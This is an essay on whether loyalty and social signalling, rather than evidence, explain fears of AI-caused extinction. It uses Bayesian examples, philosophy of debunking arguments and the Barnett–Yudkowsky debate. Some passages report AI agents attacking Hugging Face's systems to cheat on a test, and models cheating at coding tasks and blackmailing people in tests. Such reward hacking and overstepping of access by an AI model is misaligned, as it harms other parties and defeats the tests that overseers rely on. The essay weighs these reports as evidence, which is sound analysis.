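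Supporters and critics of the hypothesis should ideally design the experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Researchers who disagreed about whether political ideology makes people rigid did this in two preregistered studies of 6,181 Americans (Bowes 2025, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*). They defined rigidity as changing one's beliefs less than the evidence warrants. Rigidity about extinction risk would be harder to measure, because researchers would first have to agree on how much a given piece of evidence should change someone's estimate of the risk.

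## What a motive shows about the truth of a risk estimate

The chance that AI kills everyone doesn't depend on why anybody is worried about it. So if an experiment showed that loyalty raises members' estimates of existential risk, the real risk might be lower than they think, but the experiment alone wouldn't show that.

In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, C. S. Lewis complains that people constantly assume an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining what made him so foolish. He calls this "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor. Lewis compares testing a belief to checking a sum. To find out whether somebody added correctly, you have to work through the figures yourself, not speculate about what answer they wanted. If you find a mistake, you can then ask what caused it.

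The donor calculated that her $1 billion would save lives at $125 each by reducing the risk of extinction. Her estimate is wrong if she multiplied badly, if the risk is lower than the 10 per cent she assumed, or if the money would do less than she thinks. Wanting to please her friends might have led her to make any of these mistakes, but a critic still has to show that she made one.

A probability is harder to check than a sum. Humanity's survival wouldn't prove Anna's 10 per cent estimate wrong, just as a dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave a 10 per cent chance of rain. We should judge her estimate by how well the evidence supports it, and her motives don't change the evidence.

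### Taking someone's word for it

Most people don't know enough about AI or viruses to judge the figures that go into this sum, so they have to decide whom to believe. Motives can matter to that decision.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Genetic Fallacy*, gives a sensible rule for when to consider an idea's origin. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, which is a terrible reason to believe in it, but chemists have since found so much experimental evidence for the ring that the dream no longer matters. Without evidence like that, Yudkowsky thinks people should consider where an idea came from, and distrust someone with suspect motives whose only argument is their own authority. By this rule, a person who has only Yudkowsky's word that AI is dangerous may reasonably ask what he gains by saying so, but anyone who can follow his arguments should look at those first.

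How much a motive should matter depends on how often the speaker would give a false alarm. David, a hypothetical listener, knows nothing about AI. To keep things simple, he thinks the risk is either high or low, and starts with a 10 per cent chance that it's high. A group then warns him that it is. He believes the group would do this with a probability of 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.2 if it were low. His new figure is:

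(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 33%

David then learns that members win each other's trust by sounding worried, and decides that the probability of their warning him would have been 0.8 even if the risk were low. The same calculation now gives about 11 per cent. If they were equally likely to warn him whether the risk were high or low, his estimate would return to exactly 10 per cent.

David has no reason to go below 10, however worthless the warning turns out to be. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever anyone makes toast, hearing it isn't evidence either way about whether the house is on fire. Likewise, a critic who shows that people fear extinction out of loyalty has given David a reason to ignore them, but no evidence that he is safe.

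But if even the loyal group, with its false-alarm rate of 0.8, failed to warn David, his estimate should drop to about 5 per cent. This is why it is worth listening when a prominent worrier says he has become less worried.

In practice David won't know whether loyalty is distorting the warnings. If he thinks the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, he can use the average, 0.5. The warning then raises his risk estimate to about 17 per cent.

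He also has to ask where his original 10 per cent came from. If it came from a magazine article that quoted the same group, it already reflects the group's opinion, and discrediting the group should take his estimate below 10. This is easy to miss. A commenter on *The Genetic Fallacy* had a close friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. The commenter stopped trusting the friend but kept believing some of the friend's old claims, having forgotten where they came from.

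Discounting people's warnings may also change what they say. An effective altruist said they found the arguments of worried AI experts fairly persuasive but lowered the resulting risk estimate to about 5 per cent, partly because of the social pressures around those experts. The effective altruist noticed that such discounting gives experts a reason to exaggerate. If listeners halve every estimate, someone who wants them to believe 20 per cent has to say 40. Another member agreed that the incentive could exist but didn't see it having any effect.

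### When many people agree

Several warnings should persuade David more than a single warning would, if the people giving them reached their views separately. With the original error rates, two independent warnings would take him from 10 per cent to 69 per cent, and three would take him to 91 per cent. But if ten people are repeating what they read in the same book, their warnings count as one, and he should stay at 33 per cent.

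A shared incentive is harder to account for than a shared book. Suppose David thinks two possibilities are equally likely: all the members would warn him whatever they privately thought, because silence would look disloyal, or each of them speaks honestly and independently. One warning then raises his estimate of the risk to 15 per cent, and a second raises it to 16. Further warnings lower it, to 13 per cent by the tenth, because unanimity is more likely among people under the same pressure than among people thinking for themselves.

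Disagreement within a community can make its majority more believable. If nine members warn David and the tenth says the risk is low, then at least the pressure doesn't compel everybody, and he can give the nine warnings much more weight than if all ten had agreed. AI researchers' estimates vary widely, so they look more like this group than like a unanimous one. But they have read many of the same papers, so David still shouldn't treat more than a thousand survey answers as a thousand separate pieces of evidence.

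Incentives can mislead a listener even when everyone is honest and the listener can check every argument. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a scientist at a drug company who carefully tests a drug for the side effect most likely to make it fail. Her results are correct, but the company wants to show that the drug is safe, so its staff think almost entirely about that side effect and nobody looks for others. People worried about AI might similarly search much harder for ways it could kill everyone than for reasons it wouldn't.

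In a forum discussion of this problem, one participant replied that people have already put a lot of effort into arguments on both sides, and that uneven effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He is probably right about the broad arguments, which are decades old, but less so about arguments over newly released systems.

### Cohen's worry about Oxford

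Members can have the same doubts about themselves. One effective altruist noticed that people often become more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, and suspected that social pressure was the cause. Someone replied that people outside the community feel even more pressure in the other direction. The idea of AI killing everyone sounds so much like science fiction, they wrote, that people need time and company to take it seriously.

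The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a version of this worry. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, though both had heard the same arguments. (An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is supposed to be true purely because of what the words mean, while the truth of a synthetic one, such as "it is raining", also depends on how the world is.) Cohen was disturbed that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since going to Oxford is no evidence for it.

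Learning what caused a belief doesn't always cast doubt on it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of thinking that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. When learning about a cause does cast doubt on a belief, White thinks the doubt comes from something else, such as disagreement. On his view, Cohen should be bothered that intelligent people at Harvard think he's wrong, rather than by the cause of his belief.

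If White is right, evidence that people fear extinction out of loyalty gives them little new reason to doubt their belief, because they already know that many intelligent people disagree with them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks such evidence can give them further reason for doubt. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would have reason to doubt their beliefs. In her view, disagreement and suspicious causes are two kinds of evidence that you have made a mistake.

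Her main example is an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and leave convinced that it works. Then the experimenters email you to say that they hid subliminal cues in half of the videos, and that everyone who saw those cues came to believe what they suggested. They can't tell you which video you saw. You should now be less confident, because there is a 50 per cent chance that the cues distorted your reading of the data. You can't restore your confidence by reasoning that pet therapy obviously works and so your video must have had no cues, because that reasoning relies on the same judgement the cues may have distorted.

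Vavova turns this into a principle that you should revise your confidence in a belief, as far as you can, in proportion to how much good reason you have to think you are mistaken, provided that reason is independent of the belief and your arguments for it. The mere possibility of a mistake isn't enough. The experimenters could also have been influenced by subliminal cues, but they have no particular reason to think so and can keep trusting the data.

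On her account, Cohen does have a reason. Setting aside his view of the distinction, he thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers. Similar students had come to accept the distinction at one and reject it at the other, so at least one university was misleading its students, and he had no independent grounds for thinking it was Harvard.

Clara, the newcomer who went to dinner with people more worried than she was, can apply the same test. She should lower her estimate if she has good evidence that her friends raised it, and that they would have raised it just as much if the risk were negligible. Assuming that the risk is negligible doesn't give her that evidence. Say her estimate rose from 2 to 15 per cent over a year, and she comes to think there is an even chance that social pressure caused the whole rise. Averaging the two figures gives her 8.5 per cent. If she instead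 finds that she changed her mind because two AI researchers at dinner explained something she hadn't understood, her case is like remembering Owen's name, and she can stay at 15.

So far, Clara has only general theories about loyalty and some suggestive surveys. This is more evidence than a bare possibility would give her, but much less than the participants in the pet therapy experiment had, so a small adjustment seems reasonable.

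The adjustment could also be upward. Vavova points out that you can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected you. An engineer whose colleagues laugh at anyone who mentions extinction may have good reason to think his estimate is too low.

Some philosophers would tell Clara not to worry, because the same evidence can support more than one reasonable belief. The worried people and the sceptics who argued for eight weeks may both have been reasonable, in which case it may not matter which group Clara happened to meet first. Vavova answers that people can also fail by their own standards. If Clara normally ignores forecasters without a track record but has made an exception for her friends, she has a problem even if somebody else could reasonably believe what she does.

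(Cohen's worry applies to moral beliefs too, such as Ben's view that future generations count, but no experiment could settle those.)

### Doubters have motives too

People who call fear of extinction a signal of loyalty seldom ask what their own doubts might signal. C.S. Lewis noticed the same one-sidedness in the person he called a Bulverist, who tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while claiming to have reasons himself (quoted in a reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

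Sceptics also have audiences, jobs and investments. An engineer may own shares in an AI company, and a professor may not want to look gullible to other professors.

Investigating only one side's motives can distort a risk estimate. Suppose a second group, as reliable as the first originally seemed, assures David that the risk is low. It would say this with a probability of 0.9 if the risk were low and 0.2 if it were high. The two groups' statements cancel, so David's estimate stays at 10 per cent. It also stays there if he then learns that loyalty has made both groups equally unreliable. But if he has read only about the worried group's motives, he will discount only the warning, and his estimate will fall to 2.7 per cent even though he has learned nothing new about AI.

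The two sides' motives won't always cancel out, because one side's may be stronger. If an engineer with $1 million in shares would call AI safe almost regardless of the evidence, while a charity researcher would lose only $30,000 a year by changing her mind, David should probably discount the engineer's view more heavily than hers.

People also sometimes speak against their interests. An employee with valuable shares might warn the public with a probability of 0.5 if the risk were high, but only 0.05 if it were low, since the warning could make her poorer. Her warning would raise David's probability that the risk is high from 10 per cent to 53 per cent. A researcher at an AI safety charity who announced that the risk was negligible would deserve similar attention. In both cases David should check whether the speaker has found a new audience that rewards the change of position.

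Even a perfect cancellation only returns people to their starting estimates, which differ. If David starts at 10 per cent and his sister at 0.1 per cent, ignoring both groups leaves their estimates unchanged.

Symmetry is also no comfort to someone in Clara's position. Cohen had started worrying about Oxford's influence because Harvard had influenced its students too, so Harvard's influence gave him no reason to stop.

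### Can anyone check the predictions?

Motives would matter less if people could test the worriers' predictions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that these predictions can't be tested. The three founders of Mechanize published this criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in November 2025, eight months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

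Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book that AI systems trained by methods like today's will end up with goals very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, rather than for an existing murderous superintelligence as proof, and say the book doesn't offer such a theory. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour reveals little, since companies train AI systems to seem friendly. But a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be planning to poison everybody, and we don't take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

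The book's online appendix lists alarming incidents, such as AI models cheating at coding tasks and blackmailing people in tests. Barnett and colleagues reply that this bad behaviour is recognisably human, so it counts against the idea that AI systems have alien goals.

They also raise a technical objection. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. But evolution acts only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI systems, adjusts every connection in the network, so the critics expect it to give much closer control. A commenter on the EA Forum replied that all those adjustments come from a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA. Readers can weigh this exchange without knowing who profits from AI or who has friends in AI safety.

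Barnett and Erdil also raise the question of motive. According to one forum post, they find it suspicious that people worried about existential risk reach the same conclusion by such different arguments, whereas economists who oppose tariffs mostly give the same few reasons. The post's author wasn't convinced, because economists have a vast amount of data on tariffs and AI sceptics also give different reasons from one another.

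S.K.'s LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* answers that essay almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. argues that no existing AI system could survive without people or take over the world, so a system with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. If so, everyone should expect to see no plots for now, whether the risk is high or low. S.K. also thinks that human-like drives in an AI would be little comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

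Others dispute that the theory has never faced a test. A LessWrong commenter complained that people used to say human-level AI wasn't coming, and that when it began to look likely, they accepted that part and called the rest unfalsifiable. This is a fair point against those who thought such AI was impossible, but not against people like Barnett, who expect very powerful AI and think it will probably go well. Signs that such AI is coming don't favor the theory over their view, because both predict it.

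The prediction "AI will kill everyone", with no date attached, can never be proved false, because it could always happen next year. If it came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. The claim may still be true, but because it is so hard to check, great confidence in it is suspicious. Unfalsifiability is therefore a stronger objection to Yudkowsky and Soares than to Anna, with her estimate of 10 per cent.

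### What the attack on Hugging Face adds

People can believe that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test without trusting anyone who is worried about existential risk. The attack hit another company's systems and investigators could examine what the agents did, so to that extent it is more like the experiments on benzene than like Kekulé's dream.

People can agree that the attack happened and still disagree about what it means. The attack fits the view that AI systems pursue goals their makers never intended. But Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, as one of the most plausible future risks. The problem is also older than Yudkowsky's warnings, since a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay cited a 1998 experiment in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The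 researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

If David thinks an attack like this was twice as likely in a world where the risk is high, his figure should rise from 10 per cent to 18 per cent. If he thinks sceptics like Barnett had nearly as much reason to expect it, making it only 1.2 times as likely, his figure should rise to 12 per cent. The scale of the attack seems to favour the larger update, since cheating that spreads to another company's systems is much worse than riding a bicycle in circles. But David should remember that he hears about the attack and not about the millions of uneventful tasks agents completed in the same month.

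Future attacks could be more informative. Barnett and colleagues argue that companies make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them, as they did with cars and planes. If so, attacks like this should become rarer. If they become more frequent and more serious despite the fixes, that would be evidence against the essay's optimism.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably say that a fall in the number of attacks proves nothing, because a cleverer AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, but then they would have to accept less support from a rise. Suppose their theory gives a 60 per cent chance of more attacks over the next two years and a 40 per cent chance of fewer, while Barnett's gives 20 and 80. A rise would increase David's credence in their theory from 10 per cent to 25, and a fall would reduce it to about 5. If worried people treated both results as confirmation,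 critics could fairly call the theory unfalsifiable and would have better grounds for asking whether people believed it for reasons other than evidence. Both sides could avoid this by writing down their percentages now.

Motives stop mattering only when the other evidence is strong. David took the original warning at face value and reached 33 per cent, while his friend Emma thought it was motivated by loyalty and reached 11. The attack, read generously, is twice as likely if the risk is high, which would move them to 50 and 20 per cent, a wider gap in percentage points. Evidence 100 times as likely if the risk is high would move them to 98 and 93 per cent, and equally strong evidence of safety would move them to 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. At either extreme, it hardly matters who was right about the group's motives. The attack is much weaker evidence than that, so for now David and Emma still have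 good reason to argue about them.

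## Whether debunking arguments undercut the value placed on survival

David and Emma disagree about the group's motives, but strong enough evidence about AI would still bring their estimates together. No event could settle a disagreement about how much humanity's survival matters. If people are still around in 2200, they will know that the AI systems of the 21st century didn't kill everyone, but they won't be able to observe whether their coming to exist was as important as Ben thinks.

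If Ben came to his view of future generations because he wanted his friends' trust, can he go on holding it? The answer matters a lot to him, since nearly all his concern about extinction comes from that view.

As with a risk estimate, a critic should start by examining Ben's reasons. But moral beliefs can't be justified by further reasons indefinitely. Ben can defend his view by appealing to a more basic one, such as that a happy life is good whenever it happens, but if someone asks why he believes *that*, he may only be able to say that it seems true. Kahane (2011) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that a belief's origin matters most at this point, because the belief then rests only on an intuition.

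### From a belief's cause to a doubt about it

A debunking argument aims to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause had no connection with its truth. In Kahane's version it has two premises and a conclusion:

- **Causal premise:** a certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
- **Epistemic premise:** that process doesn't track the truth.
- **Conclusion:** the belief is unjustified.

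Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is the obvious example of a process that doesn't track the truth. A more realistic example, from Kahane, is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Once she realises this, she can't go on trusting her admiration.

The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but his lack of musical talent doesn't discredit the theory of relativity. Kahane thinks a debunking argument works only if the suspect process explains the belief so fully that nothing connected with the truth contributes to it. Someone may also form a belief for a bad reason and keep it for good reasons they find later. Even a successful argument shows only that a person isn't justified in believing something, not that it is false.

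The best-known debunking argument is about evolution. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Creatures that valued their own survival and protected their young left more descendants than creatures that saw the danger of an act as a reason to do it would have.

Street argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. Realists have to explain how natural selection is related to these truths. If there is no relation, Street says, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who were good at recognising what was truly valuable. Street replies that a simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children had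 more surviving descendants, which would have happened whether or not caring for children is truly good.

She adds that a similar argument could be made about any cause of our values that meets two conditions. The cause must have influenced so many of our values that realists who call it a distortion end up as sceptics. Its influence must also have a better scientific explanation than that people were recognising the truth.

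### Loyalty as the cause

In the loyalty version of the argument, the causal premise is that Ben values future generations because his friends trust people who do. Gaining their trust could be Ben's own motive or the function of this value in his community. The epistemic premise is that his friends would have rewarded the belief that future generations matter whether or not it was true. If both premises are true, he isn't justified in holding the belief unless he has other support for it.

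There is little evidence for the causal premise. Surveys don't show how Ben came by his view, but Syropoulos and colleagues and Schubert and colleagues used them to find that many members of the public hold a similar view, and most of those people presumably had no longtermist friends to please.

The argument also needs the strong form of the signalling hypothesis, at least about values. If Ben would care four-fifths as much about future generations without his friends' approval, loyalty explains too little of his view to satisfy the causal premise. He should then be a little less confident in it, the kind of proportional adjustment that Kahane thinks partial influences call for.

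Whether the epistemic premise holds depends on what Ben's friends reward. If they admire anyone who argues well about ethics, including people who argue that future generations don't count, their approval is a bit like a teacher's marks. If they would have praised his concern for the future however bad his arguments were, they are more like the doting mother. Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey found effective altruists split over whether the very long-term future matters most, so a member can apparently reject that view and still find many others who agree, though Ben's own friends may all hold the same view.

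It also seems hard to check whether the moral views a group rewards tend to be true. A group that rewards alarming forecasts will eventually have a record of which were right, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers to compare with the views that Ben's friends reward.

Loyalty does not meet Street's condition that the cause must have influenced a large share of our values. Ben thought that pain was bad and that people should keep their promises long before he met any effective altruists. A realist can therefore admit that loyalty distorted Ben's view of future generations without becoming a sceptic about all other values. This makes the loyalty argument much narrower than Street's, and Ben can use his other values to examine the suspect one.

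### Buhler's two posts

In March 2025 Jim Buhler published two posts on the EA Forum that apply this kind of argument to longtermism, with evolution as the cause. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler (2025) claims that beliefs about how to improve the long-term future depend on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. He argues that evolution has put no pressure on people to get such calls right. People who couldn't reason at all might have died young, but nobody did so for misjudging how their actions would affect the world a million years later. He concludes that longtermists have no good grounds for their beliefs about what to do.

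Even the belief that preventing extinction is good in the long run involves judgement calls, such as whether people will keep farming animals that have miserable lives, whether they will spread wildlife to other planets, and what another civilisation might do if humanity died out. Two experts could consider every argument and still weigh them differently.

The second post, Buhler's *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), is narrower. Buhler calls the belief that reducing existential risk is good in the long run "optimistic longtermism". He asks whether people hold it because their judgement is reliable or because evolution favoured pro-natalist beliefs, which support having more people. If evolution is the explanation, people would probably favour survival whatever it led to. He doesn't claim to know which explanation is right, but he argues that optimistic longtermists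 have to defend the view that their judgement is reliable.

Buhler stresses that the argument doesn't by itself support pessimism, because lacking a good reason to think humanity's survival makes the future better isn't a reason to think survival makes the future worse. He says people may have to remain agnostic, but he doesn't claim the argument is strong enough to make them give up optimistic longtermism.

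In the comments on *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asked whether its argument implied agnosticism about whether it would be bad for everyone to die. Buhler replied that he was claiming much less, and that his argument doesn't settle what people should believe if they abandon optimistic longtermism. He also thought the wording unfair, since it appeals to ordinary intuitions that have nothing to do with the long run. Another commenter suggested that the real question was whether it would be bad if no future people came to exist. Chappell said he had meant that loss too. On the commenter's reading, Anna can ignore the argument, because she worries about the 8 billion people alive today and doesn't need a view about the next million years to think their deaths would be terrible.

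Ben can't ignore the debunking argument, but moderate doubt would make little difference to him. His 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 100 trillion future lives. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that the long-run future would be good, and thinks a bad one would be as bad as a good one would be good. He should then count those lives at 60 per cent of their full value (0.8 − 0.2), or 60 trillion. If Buhler persuades him to lower his confidence to 65 per cent, the figure falls to 30 trillion, which is still 37,500 times Anna's 800 million.

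At 50 per cent, future generations drop out of Ben's sum altogether, and at 49 per cent he should think that extinction would be a slight improvement. So the argument matters to him mainly if it takes him all the way to agnosticism. (Buhler wouldn't describe that as a 50 per cent probability, because he thinks that on questions like this we shouldn't have a definite probability at all.)

One commenter argued that claims about welfare across the whole cosmos are so extraordinary that people should hold them to a very high standard. Chappell replied that suspending judgement is better than judging badly but worse than judging well, so it isn't automatically the responsible choice.

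### Did evolution make people want a bigger future?

Cody Fenwick, Buhler's most persistent critic in the comments, objected that anyone can invent an evolutionary story for any belief. He gave two examples, neither of which he believed. Evolution might have favoured pessimism about the distant future because pessimists would concentrate on their own families. Or it might have favoured agnosticism because thinking about the distant future takes a lot of effort and rarely affects anything. Fenwick thought that nobody should use evolution to debunk a moral belief until evolutionary psychologists had established that evolution was the best explanation for that belief.

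Buhler had a good answer to the debunking explanation of pessimism. A pessimistic longtermist cares about far-off generations and would prefer them not to exist, and it is hard to see how that attitude would help anyone survive and reproduce. But he set aside the debunking explanation of agnosticism for simplicity, which leaves a gap because he thinks people may have to settle for agnosticism. If laziness explains why people are agnostic, they didn't reach that view in a reliable way either.

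They also disagreed about whether selection had happened. Buhler thought it trivially true that people who were optimistic about humanity's future had more children, other things being equal, and said what mattered was how strong the effect was. Fenwick replied that selection works only on traits that people inherit, and that there is no reason to think longtermist beliefs are heritable or that evolution selected for them among our ancestors.

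Fenwick is right about that, and Street would agree. She thinks it implausible that people inherit full-blown moral judgements. On her account, selection worked on much cruder tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, and these tendencies then influenced the judgements people make today.

Buhler could also use her account to repair his argument. An inherited fondness for children and for staying alive could make a longtermist lean towards survival, even if no gene has anything to do with longtermism. He hints at this in his last reply to Fenwick, when he asks whether evolution has to select for concern about the long-term future to influence what longtermists think. Kahane would allow him some vagueness, because a debunker doesn't need to know which evolutionary story is true as long as some story of that kind probably is. But Buhler still has no estimate of how strong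 the influence is, and he says everything depends on that.

Fenwick's other main objection was that many people think it is good to make people happy but neither good nor bad to make more happy people. If evolution had pushed humans towards pro-natalism, this view shouldn't be so common. Buhler answered that most people who hold it aren't longtermists, and he wanted to know why those who do have opinions about the long run nearly always favour survival. Fenwick replied that natural selection acts on whole populations, so its effects should be visible in what people in general believe.

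Fenwick has the better argument here. He cited no surveys, but his claim at least fits the answers Schubert and colleagues got to their plain question about extinction. However, many more people found extinction uniquely bad when reminded to consider the long term. This could reflect a bias towards survival that appears only when people think about the distant future, as Buhler's argument requires, or people may simply judge better after thinking about what is at stake.

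The loyalty argument avoids the heritability problem, because people can learn within months what their friends approve of. Researchers could also test it on living people. But Fenwick's complaint about easy stories applies fully to it. A group could just as well trust members who care only about people alive today, or who refuse to speculate about the distant future, and a critic could explain any of these views as a signal of loyalty.

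### Could the same argument debunk every value?

Chappell rejected the whole approach. In his exchange with Buhler, he argued that evolution also led people to believe that pain is bad, and since pain is bad, that belief is true. By the same reasoning, pressure towards pro-natalism is an unreliable influence only if pro-natalism is wrong.

Buhler asked Chappell to imagine Alice, who is pro-natalist only because the belief helped her ancestors reproduce. If she is right, she is right by luck. Chappell answered that the same could be said of everyone's basic moral beliefs, because moral truths don't cause anything. He argued that people can either give up all their moral beliefs or accept the starting points that still seem right after careful thought. He admitted that this leaves a disheartening amount to luck, since two people with opposite starting points can both be consistent, but only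 one can be right.

One objection to his position comes from a case Derek Parfit discussed, in which a hypnotist chooses a moral belief at random and plants it in someone. Parfit thought that anyone who found this out could no longer assume the belief was true. Chappell replied that they couldn't just assume it before they found out, either. That is correct, but most people would surely be more worried after finding out. If Ben learned that his concern for future generations came from a hypnotist, he would have good reason to examine it before his other values. Chappell accepts that learning about a belief's origin can be a reason to re-examine it.

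Kahane is more sympathetic to debunking arguments but doubts that anyone can use them to undermine one moral view without undermining the others. Peter Singer and others have used evolutionary explanations to dismiss the common intuition that it is wrong to push one person in front of a trolley to save five. They expected utilitarianism to be unaffected, because evolution wouldn't have favoured caring equally about everyone.

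Kahane compares this to a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his grass is nothing special and that he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Ben's concern for the future may have a similar problem. If people care about their grandchildren only because of natural selection, and that origin discredits their concern, then extending it to 10^16 strangers won't justify it.

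If an evolutionary explanation undercuts the value people place on humanity's survival, it also undercuts caring about grandchildren. The same reasoning would undercut the belief that pain is bad, since evolution explains that belief at least as well as it explains a wish for humanity to continue. Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will overturn a great many of our values, including some of the most basic.

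The loyalty argument is easier to limit to particular values, but a critic still has to apply it consistently. People also win trust by caring about children with malaria. If a critic dismisses concern for future generations because friends reward it, but keeps giving to malaria charities, she needs evidence that the reward influenced the first concern more than the second. She might find, for example, that people's concern for those living in the year 3000 varies much more with the company they keep than their concern for sick children does.

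### If values depend on attitudes

Kahane points out that debunking arguments about values assume realism. The complaint that a process doesn't track the truth about value makes sense only if there is such a truth independent of our attitudes, which antirealists deny. Street describes one antirealist view on which something is valuable for a person if she would still value it after testing all her values against one another.

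Matthew Barnett, who sees morality mostly as an expression of his preferences, could therefore dismiss the loyalty argument. So could Ben if he held a similar view. Ben would ask only whether his concern for future generations fits with everything else he cares about. It might not fit if, for example, he also cares a lot about thinking for himself and finds that he took up this concern to please his friends. He might then decide to drop it, but if the discovery didn't bother him, an antirealist critic would have no objection left.

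Antirealism helps less against Buhler because some of his judgement calls are about facts that don't depend on Ben's feelings, such as whether people will still be farming animals in a thousand years.

Some realists have answers too. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism doesn't need a tracking relation, so it escapes Street's dilemma as she states it but faces another version of it.

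### What Ben can work out for himself

A value can also have support independent of its original cause. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares moral beliefs with mathematical ones. Explaining a mathematician's belief in a theorem by her upbringing and ambition would leave out that she understood the proof. Likewise, if people sometimes adopt a moral belief because they recognise a good reason for it, an explanation that mentions only evolution and social pressure is incomplete.

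Street doubts that reflection can correct for evolution's influence on our values, because we can only test a value against our other values, which evolution may have distorted too. This problem is serious when the suspected cause has influenced nearly everything we value, but much smaller when the suspected cause is a group of friends Ben met as an adult.

Ben can start from something he believed before he met his friends. For example, if he has always thought it would be wrong to bury toxic waste that will poison people in 300 years, then he already accepted that harm to people matters even when they haven't been born yet, and his friends can't have taught him that.

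But this doesn't justify counting 100 trillion lives as a loss. In this example, the people poisoned by the waste will exist whatever he does about extinction risk, whereas extinction would prevent the 100 trillion from ever existing. To count that as a loss, he also has to believe that it is good to create happy people, which those who are neutral about creating happy lives deny. He may have few reasons to offer for this belief beyond its seeming true, so his friends' approval could have influenced it more than any other part of his view.

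Ben could ask himself what he thought about creating happy people before he joined, and whether he would change his mind if his friends did. If he finds that he holds his current view only because they do, and can't find a better reason for it, he should stop relying on it. He would still have reason to worry about extinction, because a 1 per cent chance that 8 billion people will die is 80 million deaths in expectation.
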